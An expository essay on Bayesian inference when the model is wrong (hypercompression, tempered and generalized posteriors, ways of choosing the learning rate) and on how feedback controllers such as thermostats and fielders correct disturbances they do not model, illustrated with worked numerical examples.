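The log-loss guarantee for Bayesian prediction only limits how much the mixture's cumulative log loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis. In the main experiment, this limit is on average roughly 3 ln n nats, or about 14 after 100 observations. A learner can stay within it by concentrating on hypotheses near the best one, but also by mixing bad hypotheses into a good prediction, so the guarantee does not ensure that the hypotheses themselves are good. In one run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined, the mixture's cumulative log loss was more than 30 nats lower than the best hypothesis's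 after about 90 observations. This is not a problem when the only goal is low log loss, as in data compression, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayesian updating for that purpose in their *Supplementary material*.

Such a lead is nearly impossible under the learner's own assumptions. If the prior and the model were right, the mixture would beat the true hypothesis by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). For 30 nats, this bound is about one in ten trillion.

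### A case with a proof

The regression result rests on simulations, but Grünwald and Langford prove a similar result for a more artificial problem. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, they construct an example in which a Bayesian classifier never reaches the lowest achievable error rate. The example works in much the same way as the regression one.

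Each example has a label, 0 or 1, and an infinite list of binary features. Each classifier predicts that the label equals one particular feature. The good classifier's feature differs from the label on a random 20% of examples. Every other feature matches the label on "easy" examples and is random on "hard" ones. If 70% of examples are hard, each of these bad classifiers has an error rate of 35%. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example, much as the regression models assume constant noise.

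After m examples, a given bad classifier has a perfect record with probability 2^(−0.7m). There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so some always have a perfect record, and the first is typically around number 2^(0.7m) on the list. The proof uses a prior that falls off slowly, giving the kth classifier a probability of roughly 1/k, so the first classifier with a perfect record has a prior penalty of about 0.7 bits per example. The good classifier has a high prior probability, but explaining its errors takes 0.72 bits per example. The bad classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability, by a margin that grows with the data, even though it errs on 35% of new examples. Further data reveals its errors, and another bad classifier with a perfect record replaces it.

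When the best classifier errs 20% of the time, this construction can push the Bayesian error rate arbitrarily close to 36%. That gap of 16 percentage points is the largest it can produce. Taking a vote of all the classifiers, weighted by their posterior probabilities, doesn't help. However, Grünwald and Langford prove that another simple rule finds the best classifier from the same prior and the same examples, by minimizing an upper bound on the error rate known as the Occam's razor bound.

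### How general the effect is

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their regression experiment was "very 'evilly chosen'", but the result held under many variations. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results, and so did other kinds of features. Adding a little noise to the easy points weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Using only the 50-feature model also led to bad predictions and a slow recovery. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

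Fixing the noise variance well above its best value did help, as it prevents the mixture from becoming too confident at the origin. A different standard prior on the weights also helped when half the points were at the origin, where it worked well, but it failed badly when that share was somewhat higher.

There is less evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who also ran an experiment for their paper. She found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution measurements, both of which appear to have uneven noise. These two examples suggest that the effect can occur in real data, but not how common it is.

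Some cases are provably safe. Hypercompression can't occur if the model class is convex. The coin learner's class would be convex if it allowed every probability between 0.25 and 0.75. For regression, the class would have to allow any mixture of bell curves as the noise distribution, which isn't practical. A theorem by De Blasi and Walker guarantees eventual recovery if, roughly, a finite number of small neighbourhoods can cover the class. This explains the recovery with 50 or 100 features. In their supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that the condition fails when the number of features is unlimited, which leaves permanent failure possible but doesn't prove that it happens.

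### Would a careful analyst notice?

The objection that no competent analyst would fit this model to these data seems right for this particular experiment. Any plot would show that half the observations lie on a single point, and a model in which the noise varies with x would remove the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen regard model checking as crucial and point out that a plot of the mixture's variance reveals the misfit.

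They reply that people often use models they know to be wrong because some member of the class is good enough for the job. Their examples include spam filters and language models that use only the previous few words. An analyst who does this has accepted the misfit and expects updating to find the good member, which it failed to do here. Jewson agrees that better modelling would remove many of these problems, but warns that it can make models harder to interpret and slower to compute, and that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

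A learner could also check for misspecification without knowing the truth, by comparing the mixture's log loss with the average log loss of hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior. In the simulation, the random draws predicted terribly until about the hundredth observation, while the mixture predicted well. For a simpler kind of class, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a Bayesian should expect the total gap between the two losses to stay small, so a large gap is strong evidence of misspecification.

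Correcting the posterior's width with the sandwich covariance wouldn't improve the predictions, because it leaves the average curve where it was. Raising the likelihood to a power below one, as in a tempered posterior, can move that curve, and it worked well in these experiments. But Grünwald and van Ommen point out that tempering can't make up for a prior that puts too little probability near the best hypothesis, and that it doesn't help if the hypothesis with the lowest log loss is the wrong one for the task. For example, someone who wants a small absolute error needs the median of y, whereas these regression models find the mean. Replacing the log loss with the absolute error solves that, but serving several unrelated goals with one posterior is still an open problem. If the aim is to understand the data, the need for a low power mainly shows that the model is wrong and may need changing.

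## Tempered and generalized posteriors

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, raising the likelihood to a power below one made the posterior concentrate on good curves again. This change to Bayes' rule follows naturally from writing the rule as the solution to an optimization problem.

### Bayes' rule as an optimization problem

Write π for the prior and q for any set of probabilities the learner might hold over the hypotheses once the data are in. The posterior is the q that minimizes

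E_q[−ln P(data | h)] + KL(q‖π)

The first term is the hypotheses' log loss, averaged using the weights in q. The second penalizes moving away from the prior. The idea goes back to Zellner (1988), and Jewson credits Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) with the clearest account of what it means when the model is wrong.

The first inspector's first defective part shows the trade-off. Keeping the prior of one half on each defect rate gives a total of 1.75 nats, all of it log loss. Moving all the probability to the rate of three in ten cuts the log loss to 1.20 but adds a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.90. Bayes' rule puts 0.75 on three in ten and 0.25 on the other rate, for a total of 1.61, which is the lowest any split can achieve.

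Multiplying the log loss by a positive number η, the learning rate, gives the tempered posterior:

P_η(h | data) ∝ π(h) × P(data | h)^η

Replacing the log loss with some other loss ℓ gives the generalized posterior, which statisticians also call a Gibbs posterior:

P_ℓ(h | data) ∝ π(h) × exp(−η Σ ℓ(h, xᵢ))

An η of one gives ordinary updating, and an η of zero leaves the learner with the prior. For values in between, each observation counts as a fraction of one. With η = 0.1, the first inspector's odds on three in ten after 1,000 parts are about 6.5 to one, compared with 130 million to one under ordinary updating. But after 10,000 parts with the same share of defects, the odds are back at 130 million to one, so a fixed η delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it.

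What justifies any of these posteriors once the learner admits that the likelihood is false? They can no longer be the probabilities that each hypothesis is true, since none is. According to Jewson, the ordinary posterior remains valid for anyone who accepts that the two terms measure the right things. The argument for the KL penalty is that a learner who updates on the data in two batches then ends up in the same place as one who uses them all at once. The argument for the log loss is that it is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability a hypothesis gave to what actually happened. (A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score.)

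Neither argument determines η. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss, but it changes how tightly the posterior concentrates around that hypothesis. Jewson warns that the optimization doesn't make the resulting spread meaningful, so the analyst has to calibrate it.

### What a learning rate can repair

For the learner that assumed a noise variance of 1 when the real variance was 9, the 95% intervals contained the true average only 49% of the time. Tempering divides the posterior variance by η. With η = 1/9, the posterior variance rises from 1/n to 9/n, which is the estimate's real variance, and the intervals contain the true average 95% of the time. For any single parameter in a large sample, the η that gives correct coverage is H/V, where H is the curvature of the log loss and V is the variance of the score. The learner with a duplicate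 of every measurement needs η = 1/2, which undoes the duplication.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small enough η works more generally. For each hypothesis, they divide its likelihood by that of the best hypothesis, raise this ratio to the power η, and multiply the true distribution of the data by the result. These products form a new model, which contains the truth because the ratio is one for the best hypothesis. Ordinary updating on the new model gives exactly the tempered posterior for the old one. In the noise example, η = 1/9 turns the learner's bell curves of variance 1 into bell curves of variance 9, so the learner behaves as if it had assumed the right noise. If η is any larger, the new "distributions" add up to more than one and the argument fails.

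A suitable η doesn't always exist. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* that one does for a broad family of models, including linear and logistic regression, if the model's regression curve is correct and only its noise is misspecified, and if extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. Convergence then takes roughly 1/η times as long.

A single η also can't correct two intervals that need different adjustments. Suppose each observation is a pair of readings from two instruments, and the learner assumes a noise variance of 1 for both, when the true variances are 9 for the first and 1 for the second. Setting η = 1/9 corrects the first interval but makes the second three times too wide, while η = 1 gives the right second interval but puts the first back at 49% coverage. Jewson describes methods that instead reshape the loss separately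 in each direction, so that the whole posterior has the sandwich covariance.

### Choosing η

The right η depends on the truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm does this by testing each candidate on data it hasn't yet used:

1. List the candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about a fifth smaller than the one before.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
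3. Work out the log loss to expect on the new observation from a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

SafeBayes differs from learning η by Bayes' rule in its third step. Bayes' rule would score the mixture of all the hypotheses, and hypercompression makes that score misleadingly good, so it tends to select an η near one. When Grünwald and van Ommen learned η by Bayes' rule in the model with all 50 features, the method failed just as ordinary updating had.

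SafeBayes did well in their main experiment. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did when the model was correct, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. Raising the number of features to 100 made little difference. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating. De Heide and colleagues got similar results with a different prior and curves built from sines and cosines. Their ordinary posterior fitted the noise in 50 data points, while a posterior with η = 0.25 stayed close to the true flat line.

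Syring and Martin's method, which Wu and Martin (2020) describe in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, aims for intervals of the right width, whereas SafeBayes aims for hypotheses that predict well. The method treats the dataset as if it were the whole population, draws many artificial datasets from it, and calculates how often the tempered 95% region contains the estimate from the full data. If the proportion is below 95%, the algorithm lowers η, and if it is above, it raises η. These adjustments form a feedback loop whose gain shrinks at each step so that η settles. The method is slow because, as *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) points out, every candidate η requires refitting the model to many artificial datasets.

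Lyddon and colleagues avoid this with a formula derived by matching the posterior's spread to that of the Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the observations at random many times and records how much the estimate moves. For one parameter the formula gives H/V, which is 1/9 in the noise example. For the two instruments it is 5/9, a compromise under which the first interval has 62% coverage and the second has 99%.

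Holmes and Walker instead choose η so that the learner gains as much information from an observation, on average, as it would if its model were true. In the noise example, this rule never gives an η below 1/3, even with a very narrow prior, so coverage never gets above 74%.

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior comes from a different question. Ordinary updating asks how probable a hypothesis is given that it produced exactly these data. Miller and Dunson ask how probable it is given that it produced data close to these, which allows for some distortion between the model and the world. If closeness means a small KL divergence, and the size of the allowed distortion is itself uncertain in a particular way, the answer is approximately a tempered posterior with

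η = α / (α + n)

where a larger α means that the analyst expects a smaller distortion. The total weight of the data, ηn, can never exceed α. With α = 100, the first inspector's odds on three in ten level off at about 6.5 to one, however many parts come down the line. Of the methods here for choosing η, this is the only one designed to keep a learner with a wrong model permanently unsure. The analyst has to supply α, though, and a learner whose model happens to be right stays unsure as well.

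### How the methods compare

Wu and Martin tested four methods for choosing η on simulated data: SafeBayes, information matching, the bootstrap formula and coverage matching. When the noise variance was slightly wrong, all four gave intervals with coverage close to 95%. As the error grew, coverage fell well below 95% under SafeBayes and information matching but stayed close to it under the other two. In a regression where the noise's standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on the input, only coverage matching reached 95%. The estimates were about equally accurate under all four methods, so in these tests η affected little except the width of the intervals. Coverage matching is designed to achieve the target coverage, and Wu and Martin note that nobody had proved that it works in general.

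Every method failed in Wu and Martin's last example, where they estimated how large an improvement in a measurement such as blood pressure has to be before patients feel better. They used a logistic regression whose curve had the wrong shape. When the shape was badly wrong, no choice of η gave good intervals. Even when it was only slightly wrong, coverage got worse with more data, because the posterior was converging to the wrong threshold and tempering doesn't change the value it converges to.

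These methods all use the data to choose η, but most theory treats it as a constant. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove results for an η that depends on the data in any way. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. If η shrinks at the rate 1/n, as in the coarsened posterior, the prior still affects the posterior however large n gets, and this result no longer holds. The posterior mean requires a stricter condition. It is close enough to the maximum likelihood estimate to have the same usual error bars only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

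These cases arise in the same paper's simulations. In a regression that left out a relevant variable, SafeBayes selected a constant η. A form of cross-validation that scores the mixture's predictions selected values that shrank roughly as 1/n. Splitting the data into a training set and a test set gave an effectively infinite η about half the time, which amounts to discarding the posterior and keeping a single estimate. On wage data for 28,155 American men, SafeBayes selected values close to one for every model Ray and colleagues tried. Their guarantees apply to the posterior's shape and centre, not to the coverage of its intervals. For instance, if η keeps shrinking towards zero, the posterior narrows more slowly than the estimate's error shrinks, and the intervals become far too wide.

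Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, put a prior on η and use held-out data to infer its posterior. They compute the tempered posterior from the rest of the data and judge each η by how well that posterior predicts the held-out observations. Predicting these one at a time leads to an η suited to forecasting, while predicting them jointly favours an η whose posterior puts high density on the pseudo-true parameter. The method gives a range of plausible values for η and can estimate other settings of the loss at the same time.

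### Changing the loss

Wu and Martin succeeded on the blood pressure problem, where tempering had failed, by changing the loss. They dropped the logistic regression and scored each candidate threshold by the share of patients it misclassified. When they set η by coverage matching, the intervals for the threshold reached 95% coverage. SafeBayes gave too large an η, and its intervals had less than 95% coverage, sometimes much less.

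Other losses protect against outliers. Suppose a learner estimates a temperature from ten readings, assuming bell-curve noise with a variance of 1. Nine readings are spread evenly around 20 degrees, and the tenth is recorded as 200 because of a missing decimal point. The mean, 38 degrees, has the lowest log loss, even though it is far from every reading. This is because 20 degrees gives the tenth reading almost no probability, which results in a loss of about 16,200 nats on that reading.

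The β-divergence leads to a loss with a ceiling. For a hypothesis with density p, the loss on a reading x is

ℓ_β = −p(x)^(β−1) / (β−1) + (1/β) ∫ p(z)^β dz

As β approaches one, this becomes equivalent to log loss. In the temperature example the integral is the same for every hypothesis, so only the first term matters. With β = 1.5, that term always lies between −1.26 and 0, so no reading can count against a hypothesis by more than 1.26. The loss is then lowest at 20 degrees. If the model is right and there are no outliers, however, the learner needs about 19% more data than with log loss to reach the same precision. And if the tenth reading came from a real fire, the learner has ignored the evidence of it.

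The maximum mean discrepancy serves a similar purpose without a formula for p. It uses a similarity score, typically one that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A hypothesis scores well if the values it generates are about as similar to the data as they are to each other. Since similarity can't fall below zero, a distant reading has limited influence. Jewson notes that such losses suit models that can simulate data but whose likelihood can't be calculated.

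When the model is wrong, these losses can lead to different "best" hypotheses, so choosing a loss means deciding which features of the data matter. η is also harder to set when the loss isn't a log-likelihood, because such a loss has no natural scale.

### Posteriors that aim at prediction

All the posteriors so far score hypotheses one at a time. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the mixture instead. With log loss, their posterior is the q that minimizes

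−(λ/n) Σ ln [Σ q(h) P(xᵢ | h)] + KL(q‖π)

where λ is a learning rate for the whole dataset. The only difference from a tempered posterior is that the averaging over hypotheses happens inside the logarithm.

This changes the result for the first inspector. If the defect rates of one in ten and three in ten each get a probability of one half, their mixture predicts defects at the true rate of two in ten. After 1,000 parts, the mixture's log loss is about 26 nats lower than that of three in ten alone, and because the mixture is also the prior, it incurs no penalty. The inspector therefore stays evenly split between the two rates, however much data arrives. The learner with the fair coin would approach probabilities of 4/7 for the 0.2 hypothesis and 3/7 for the 0.9 hypothesis, which together predict heads half the time.

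The paper proves that if some mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single hypothesis, then with enough data such a posterior predicts better than the generalized posterior based on the same score. If one hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates on it much as an ordinary one does. If some mixture matches the truth, its predictions also become calibrated, meaning events happen as often as it predicts. If no mixture matches the truth, its predictions will continue to differ from the truth however much data it receives.

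This approach is almost the reverse of SafeBayes, and a posterior that favors mixtures with low log loss does not protect against hypercompression. The approach suits someone who needs forecasts under the chosen score, but it is riskier for someone who wants to know which curve is right.

The predictively oriented posterior is also harder to compute. There is no simple rule for updating it with each new observation, and no explicit formula for its density. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, get around the lack of a formula by drawing m hypotheses together and scoring the average of their predictions. Standard sampling software can do this, and the bound on the extra prediction error falls in proportion to 1/m.

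### Objections to tempering

A wider posterior can leave predictions almost as narrow as before. Suppose the learner with the wrong noise variance has 100 measurements and predicts the next one. Its predictive variance is the assumed noise variance plus the posterior variance, which comes to 1.01 with ordinary updating and 1.09 with η = 1/9, while the real noise variance is 9. Tempering corrects the interval for the average, but the 95% interval for the next measurement still contains that measurement only about half the time.

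McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Once the posterior has concentrated, every η within a fixed range gives nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. It is therefore nearly impossible to identify the η that predicts best.

The theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis, which did not happen during the first hundred observations of the regression experiment. The paper accepts that tempering can help in small samples. For larger ones, it cites a proposal by Wu and Martin to temper the likelihood a second time when making the prediction. In the noise example, the second tempering widens the bell curve for the next measurement to the correct variance of 9.

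Neural networks appeared to need an η above one. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a posterior over their weights, predicted better when that posterior was sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives. They named this the cold posterior effect. It was puzzling because most work on misspecified models recommended making the posterior flatter.

Aitchison (2021) suggested that the effect comes from how people build image datasets. If three people label each picture and the dataset keeps only those on which all three agree, each label carries the evidence of three, and the right η is 3. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped training on altered copies of the same images, a practice the usual likelihood doesn't properly account for. Both explanations attribute the effect to a flawed likelihood, so it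 is more a reason not to assume that η should be below one than a reason to reject tempering. The 2024 theorem doesn't settle the question, because Bayesian neural networks never meet its assumptions.

Another objection to tempering comes from the standard argument for Bayes' rule, which is that anyone who updates differently will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Before seeing a part, the first inspector's probabilities imply odds of three to one on the three-in-ten hypothesis if the part is defective. With η = 1/2, the inspector will offer only 1.7 to one after seeing a defect. Someone who knows this can bet at both odds and profit whatever the truth is.

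A defender can reply that the argument applies only to people who would bet at the odds their model implies, and an inspector who already thinks the model is wrong shouldn't bet at those odds. A fixed η also keeps the weaker form of coherence, in which the order and grouping of the data don't matter. Choosing η from the data loses even this weaker form, because a new observation can change η and therefore the weight of every earlier observation.

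The most practical objection is that a well-chosen η is right only for conditions like those that produced the data used to choose it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the held-out data come from the same process as later cases. Suppose the learner has correctly set η = 1/9, and then its instrument wears out and the noise's standard deviation triples from 3 to 9. Intervals based on the new readings are again three times too narrow, and their coverage falls back to 49%. Recomputing η from recent data, which is similar to forgetting, would eventually give the new value of 1/81, but until enough readings from the worn instrument accumulate, the learner keeps reporting intervals that are too narrow at the same stated confidence.

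## How feedback corrects disturbances it does not model

A feedback controller, such as the thermostat in a heated room, can respond immediately to some kinds of change without finding out what has changed, unlike a learner that has to re-estimate its learning rate.

### Three ways to heat a room

Let x be the room's temperature in degrees and u the heater's setting, and suppose that

dx/dt = −ax + bu + d

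Here a is how quickly the room loses heat, b is the strength of the heater, and d is the disturbance. The target temperature, r, is 20, a and b are both 1, and time is in hours. The disturbance d is 0 when it is 0 degrees outside and becomes −5 if the outside temperature falls to −5.

The temperature stops changing when ax = bu + d. A planner who assumes d is zero therefore sets u to 20. If d is actually −5, the room settles at 15.

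A proportional controller sets u = K(r − x), where K is the gain. With a gain of 9, the room settles at 17.5, where the 2.5-degree error produces 22.5 units of heating, just enough to hold that temperature. In general, the remaining error is (ar − d)/(a + bK), so a higher gain shrinks it but never removes it. Adding the planner's 20 units to the controller's output brings the room to 19.5, because the feedback then only has to correct the plan's error.

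Integral action changes the heater's setting for as long as any error remains:

du/dt = k(r − x)

If the room reaches a steady state, u has stopped changing, so du/dt is zero. Since k isn't zero, r − x must be zero. This argument doesn't depend on the values of a, b and d, which only determine the heater's final setting, (ar − d)/b, or 25 here. If the heater loses half its power, so that b is 0.5, the planner's room drops to 5 degrees, while the integral controller raises u to 50 and returns its room to 20.

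This argument establishes the final temperature only if the temperature settles. In this equation it always settles when a, b and k are positive, but delays in a real room can make the loop unstable. The correction also takes time. With k = 1, if the cold arrives suddenly when the room is at 20, the temperature falls to 17.3 after about 70 minutes, then rises slightly above the target before settling.

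Engineers often combine both kinds of correction with a third in a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With e for the error, r − x, its rule is

u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error and the integral term to the accumulated past error. With K_P and K_I both set to 9 and no derivative term, the room temperature falls only to 19.6 in the same cold snap, then returns to 20 without overshooting.

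The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, in effect extrapolating the error a short way ahead. Suppose the room is two degrees too cold but warming at four degrees an hour. At that rate, the error will be one degree in a quarter of an hour, so the controller eases off early. This helps when a radiator stays hot after the heater turns down. But extrapolation also magnifies sensor noise. A jump of 0.1 degrees in one second is a rate of 360 degrees an hour, which shifts the error predicted a quarter of an hour ahead by 90 degrees.

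### What the loop still assumes

Integral action works without a value for b as long as the assumed sign of b is correct. If someone wires the heater so that b is −1, zero error is still a steady state, but any departure from it grows, eventually doubling about every 67 minutes until the heater reaches its limit.

The heater must also be powerful enough. Holding the room at 20 in the cold takes 25 units, so a heater with a maximum of 22 leaves it at 17. The integral keeps growing by three units an hour, and after ten hours at 17 degrees the controller's command has reached 52 units. When the cold ends, the room climbs to about 22 and stays too warm for about 16 hours before the heater starts to turn down. Engineers call this windup, and they can prevent it by pausing the integral whenever the heater is at its limit.

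The sensor has to measure the variable being controlled. If a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor, integral action brings the sensor's reading to 20 degrees but leaves the room colder than that.

Finally, the disturbance has to be constant or change slowly. If the outside temperature falls steadily by one degree an hour, the integral controller with k = 1 leaves the room one degree too cold for as long as the fall continues.

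### Resisting a disturbance without sensing it

In his 2009 post, Kennaway describes a task in which a person uses a mouse to keep a moving mark on a screen lined up with a fixed one. The moving mark's position is the mouse's position plus a drifting disturbance that the program never displays. The correlation between the mouse and the disturbance is typically about −0.99, and Kennaway scored −0.987. The correlation between the mouse and the moving mark, which the person can see, is close to zero. *Nature of Control*, an online version of the task, reports similar figures.

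The high correlation follows from doing the task well, because if the mouse's position plus the disturbance stays near zero, the mouse's position must be close to minus the disturbance. The task therefore shows that people can cancel a disturbance they can't see, but it doesn't show how they do it. A person who kept track of the mouse could work out the disturbance by subtraction, and perhaps predict where it would drift next.

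*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that a controller can correct a disturbance without predicting it. The paper simulates an integral controller with a gain of 100. The controlled variable is the sum of the controller's output and a disturbance that varies randomly on a timescale of about a second. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controlled variable. The remaining error varied about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance.

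The alternative is to measure the disturbance and calculate the output that offsets it. In another of Kennaway's simulations, an observer can measure the part of the disturbance that accounts for 90% of its variance. Cancelling that part perfectly would still leave a standard deviation of 0.318. The feedback loop, which measured none of the disturbance, left 0.046. But the loop has to be faster than the disturbance. When Kennaway reduced the gain to 1 and made the disturbance ten times as fast, the output no longer correlated with the disturbance.

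Feedback can also handle more complicated tasks. *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) describes a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints, each with its own PID controller. Six more controllers control the body's height, position and orientation by setting targets for the joints. No controller senses outside forces, and the robot has no model of itself or its surroundings. When Kennaway switches on a force pushing down on the body, almost nothing appears to happen, because the legs push back about equally hard. If he switches off the height controller, the robot drops to the ground, and when he switches it back on, the robot lifts itself again.

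The robot can also climb stairs it cannot detect, as long as it lifts its feet high enough. Getting this to work took some knowledge on Kennaway's part. An earlier version measured its tilt relative to gravity and couldn't climb the stairs, because a body of that shape has to lean with them. Kennaway then had the robot measure tilt relative to the plane of its feet. He also chose the gains by intuition and adjusted them by trial and error.

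The robot exists only in a simulation, which treats each leg movement as instantaneous while the robot walks. The integral terms are off by default, so a steady push should still shift the body slightly, as the cold shifted the room's temperature under proportional control.

### How people catch a ball

There is evidence that people use feedback to catch a ball. The rule from the discussion of Kennaway's post, which was to keep the ball in a constant direction, isn't quite what fielders do, because their gaze keeps rising as they run. In 1968 Chapman proposed a rule that fits this better. Suppose a ball flies in a parabola towards a fielder standing exactly where it will land. At time t in a flight of duration T, its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the fielder is w(T − t), where w is its horizontal speed. If α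 is the angle at which the fielder looks up at it, then

tan α = gt / 2w

If a ball is going to land where a fielder is standing, the tangent of its angle of elevation from the fielder, tan α, increases at a constant rate. The increase speeds up if the ball is going to land behind the fielder and slows down if it is going to land in front. The acceleration of tan α is therefore an error that the fielder can correct by running backwards or forwards.

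McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers as a bowling machine 45 metres away fired balls that landed up to about ten metres in front of or behind them. The catchers ran so that the tangent of the angle of elevation of their gaze to the ball had an acceleration close to zero. The acceleration showed a statistically reliable departure from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. McLeod and Dienes also found that this rule works despite air resistance, which can shorten a well-hit baseball's flight by up to 40%.

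These catchers were usually still moving when they caught the ball, except when they had only a metre or two to go. A fielder who knew where the ball would land could have run there and waited. When the machine sent the ball on a higher, longer flight to about the same place, the catchers ran more slowly instead of arriving early. In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes extended the rule to balls that land to one side. Their simulated fielder took paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

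Normal flights can't fully show whether fielders follow Chapman's rule or predict the landing point, because both methods may produce much the same path. Fink, Foo and Warren therefore tested 12 varsity baseball and softball players with virtual balls that flew in physically impossible ways. Brown University (2010) reported that the players kept adjusting to cancel the acceleration, as Chapman's rule predicts.

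A newer experiment provides evidence against the rule. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people chase virtual footballs under normal gravity and under gravity 10% stronger or weaker. Stronger gravity made their paths curve more when the ball landed in front of them and less when it landed behind, whereas the rule predicted a symmetrical pattern. The results fitted better with a model in which people use gravity and the ball's size to estimate where and when it will land. The rule still fitted less well when it was given more adjustable parameters.

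In Aguado and López-Moliner's model, the fielder still keeps updating the prediction while running, rather than planning the catch once and carrying out the plan. Under normal gravity, the model's predictions are also nearly identical to those of Chapman's rule. The experiment suggests that people combine feedback with some knowledge of physics, though it was rather artificial, since every ball landed three metres away, there was no air resistance, and the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that Chapman's rule also leaves out how fielders judge whether they can reach a ball at all.

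### The internal model principle

Kennaway writes of thermostats and similar devices that "they model nothing, they predict nothing, they learn nothing." The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, shows that perfect control does require a kind of model. Wonham (2018) states it in two parts. A controller that works from the error and holds it at exactly zero must contain an internal model of the disturbances it cancels. If the error must also stay at zero when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller must both use error feedback and contain such a model.

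"Internal model" here has the narrow meaning given in *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model*, which is a subsystem that can generate every disturbance in the class. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) warns that this need not be an explicit model, despite the name.

While the error is zero, the controller's input is zero, but it must still offset the disturbance, so it has to be able to generate the offsetting signal itself. An integrator can do this for constant disturbances. With zero error, du/dt is zero, so the heater stays at whatever setting the earlier errors brought it to. Integral action can therefore fully cancel a steady cold spell without a measurement of how cold it is.

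Integral action can't fully cancel a sinusoidal disturbance, because an integrator can't generate a sine wave on its own. Suppose d follows a sine wave between −5 and 5 every 24 hours. If the heater stays at the planner's 20 units, the room's temperature swings by about 4.8 degrees either side of 20. Integral action with k = 1 reduces this to about 1.4 degrees. If the cycle takes only 6.3 hours, integral action increases the swing from 3.5 degrees to 5, because the correction arrives out of step with the disturbance.

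The lecture notes *Integral action* describe this in terms of frequency. An integrator's gain at frequency ω is k/ω, so it responds more weakly to faster disturbances. The gain is infinite only at zero frequency, when the error is constant.

Cancelling the daily swing takes an oscillator with the same period. One way to build it is to add to the heater's setting a quantity q that obeys

d²q/dt² + ω²q = de/dt

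where ω is 2π/24. When the error is zero, q continues as a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, and the errors that came before have set its size and timing. With this addition to the integral controller, the daily swing dies away completely. The controller doesn't need to know how large the swing is or what causes it, but it does need the right period. If the cycle actually takes 25 hours, a swing of about 0.1 degrees remains.

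*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a version of the principle for systems with several inputs and outputs. A controller can follow a class of target signals perfectly and robustly only if it keeps the loop stable and contains a generator for the signals that don't die out by themselves. According to the paper, this condition may be stricter than necessary if the controller only has to reject disturbances.

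The theorem doesn't apply to good but imperfect control. Kennaway's simulated controller had only an integrator, which can't generate a randomly wandering disturbance, but it still removed about 96% of the variation.

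## How much model error a feedback loop tolerates

A mistimed correction can make an error worse, as it did with the room's 6.3-hour temperature cycle. Every feedback loop has some version of this problem, which limits how strongly the loop can act and how much error its designer's model can contain.

### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine to its supply and gets each laboratory result τ days after taking the sample. The chlorine level is the dose plus a disturbance, and an integral controller changes the dose at a rate of k times the latest reported error. If x is the level's distance from its target, then after a disturbance

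dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

With no delay, any positive k works, and a larger one corrects faster. Suppose instead that the delay is one day, k is 2 per day, and the level suddenly drops by one unit. For the first day, the reports don't show the drop. Throughout the second day, they show a level one unit too low, so the dose rises by two units and the level ends the day one unit too high. The reports still show a shortage, so the dose keeps rising until the level is 1.5 units too high. The next swing takes it 2.1 units too low, and the swings keep growing, doubling in size about every four days.

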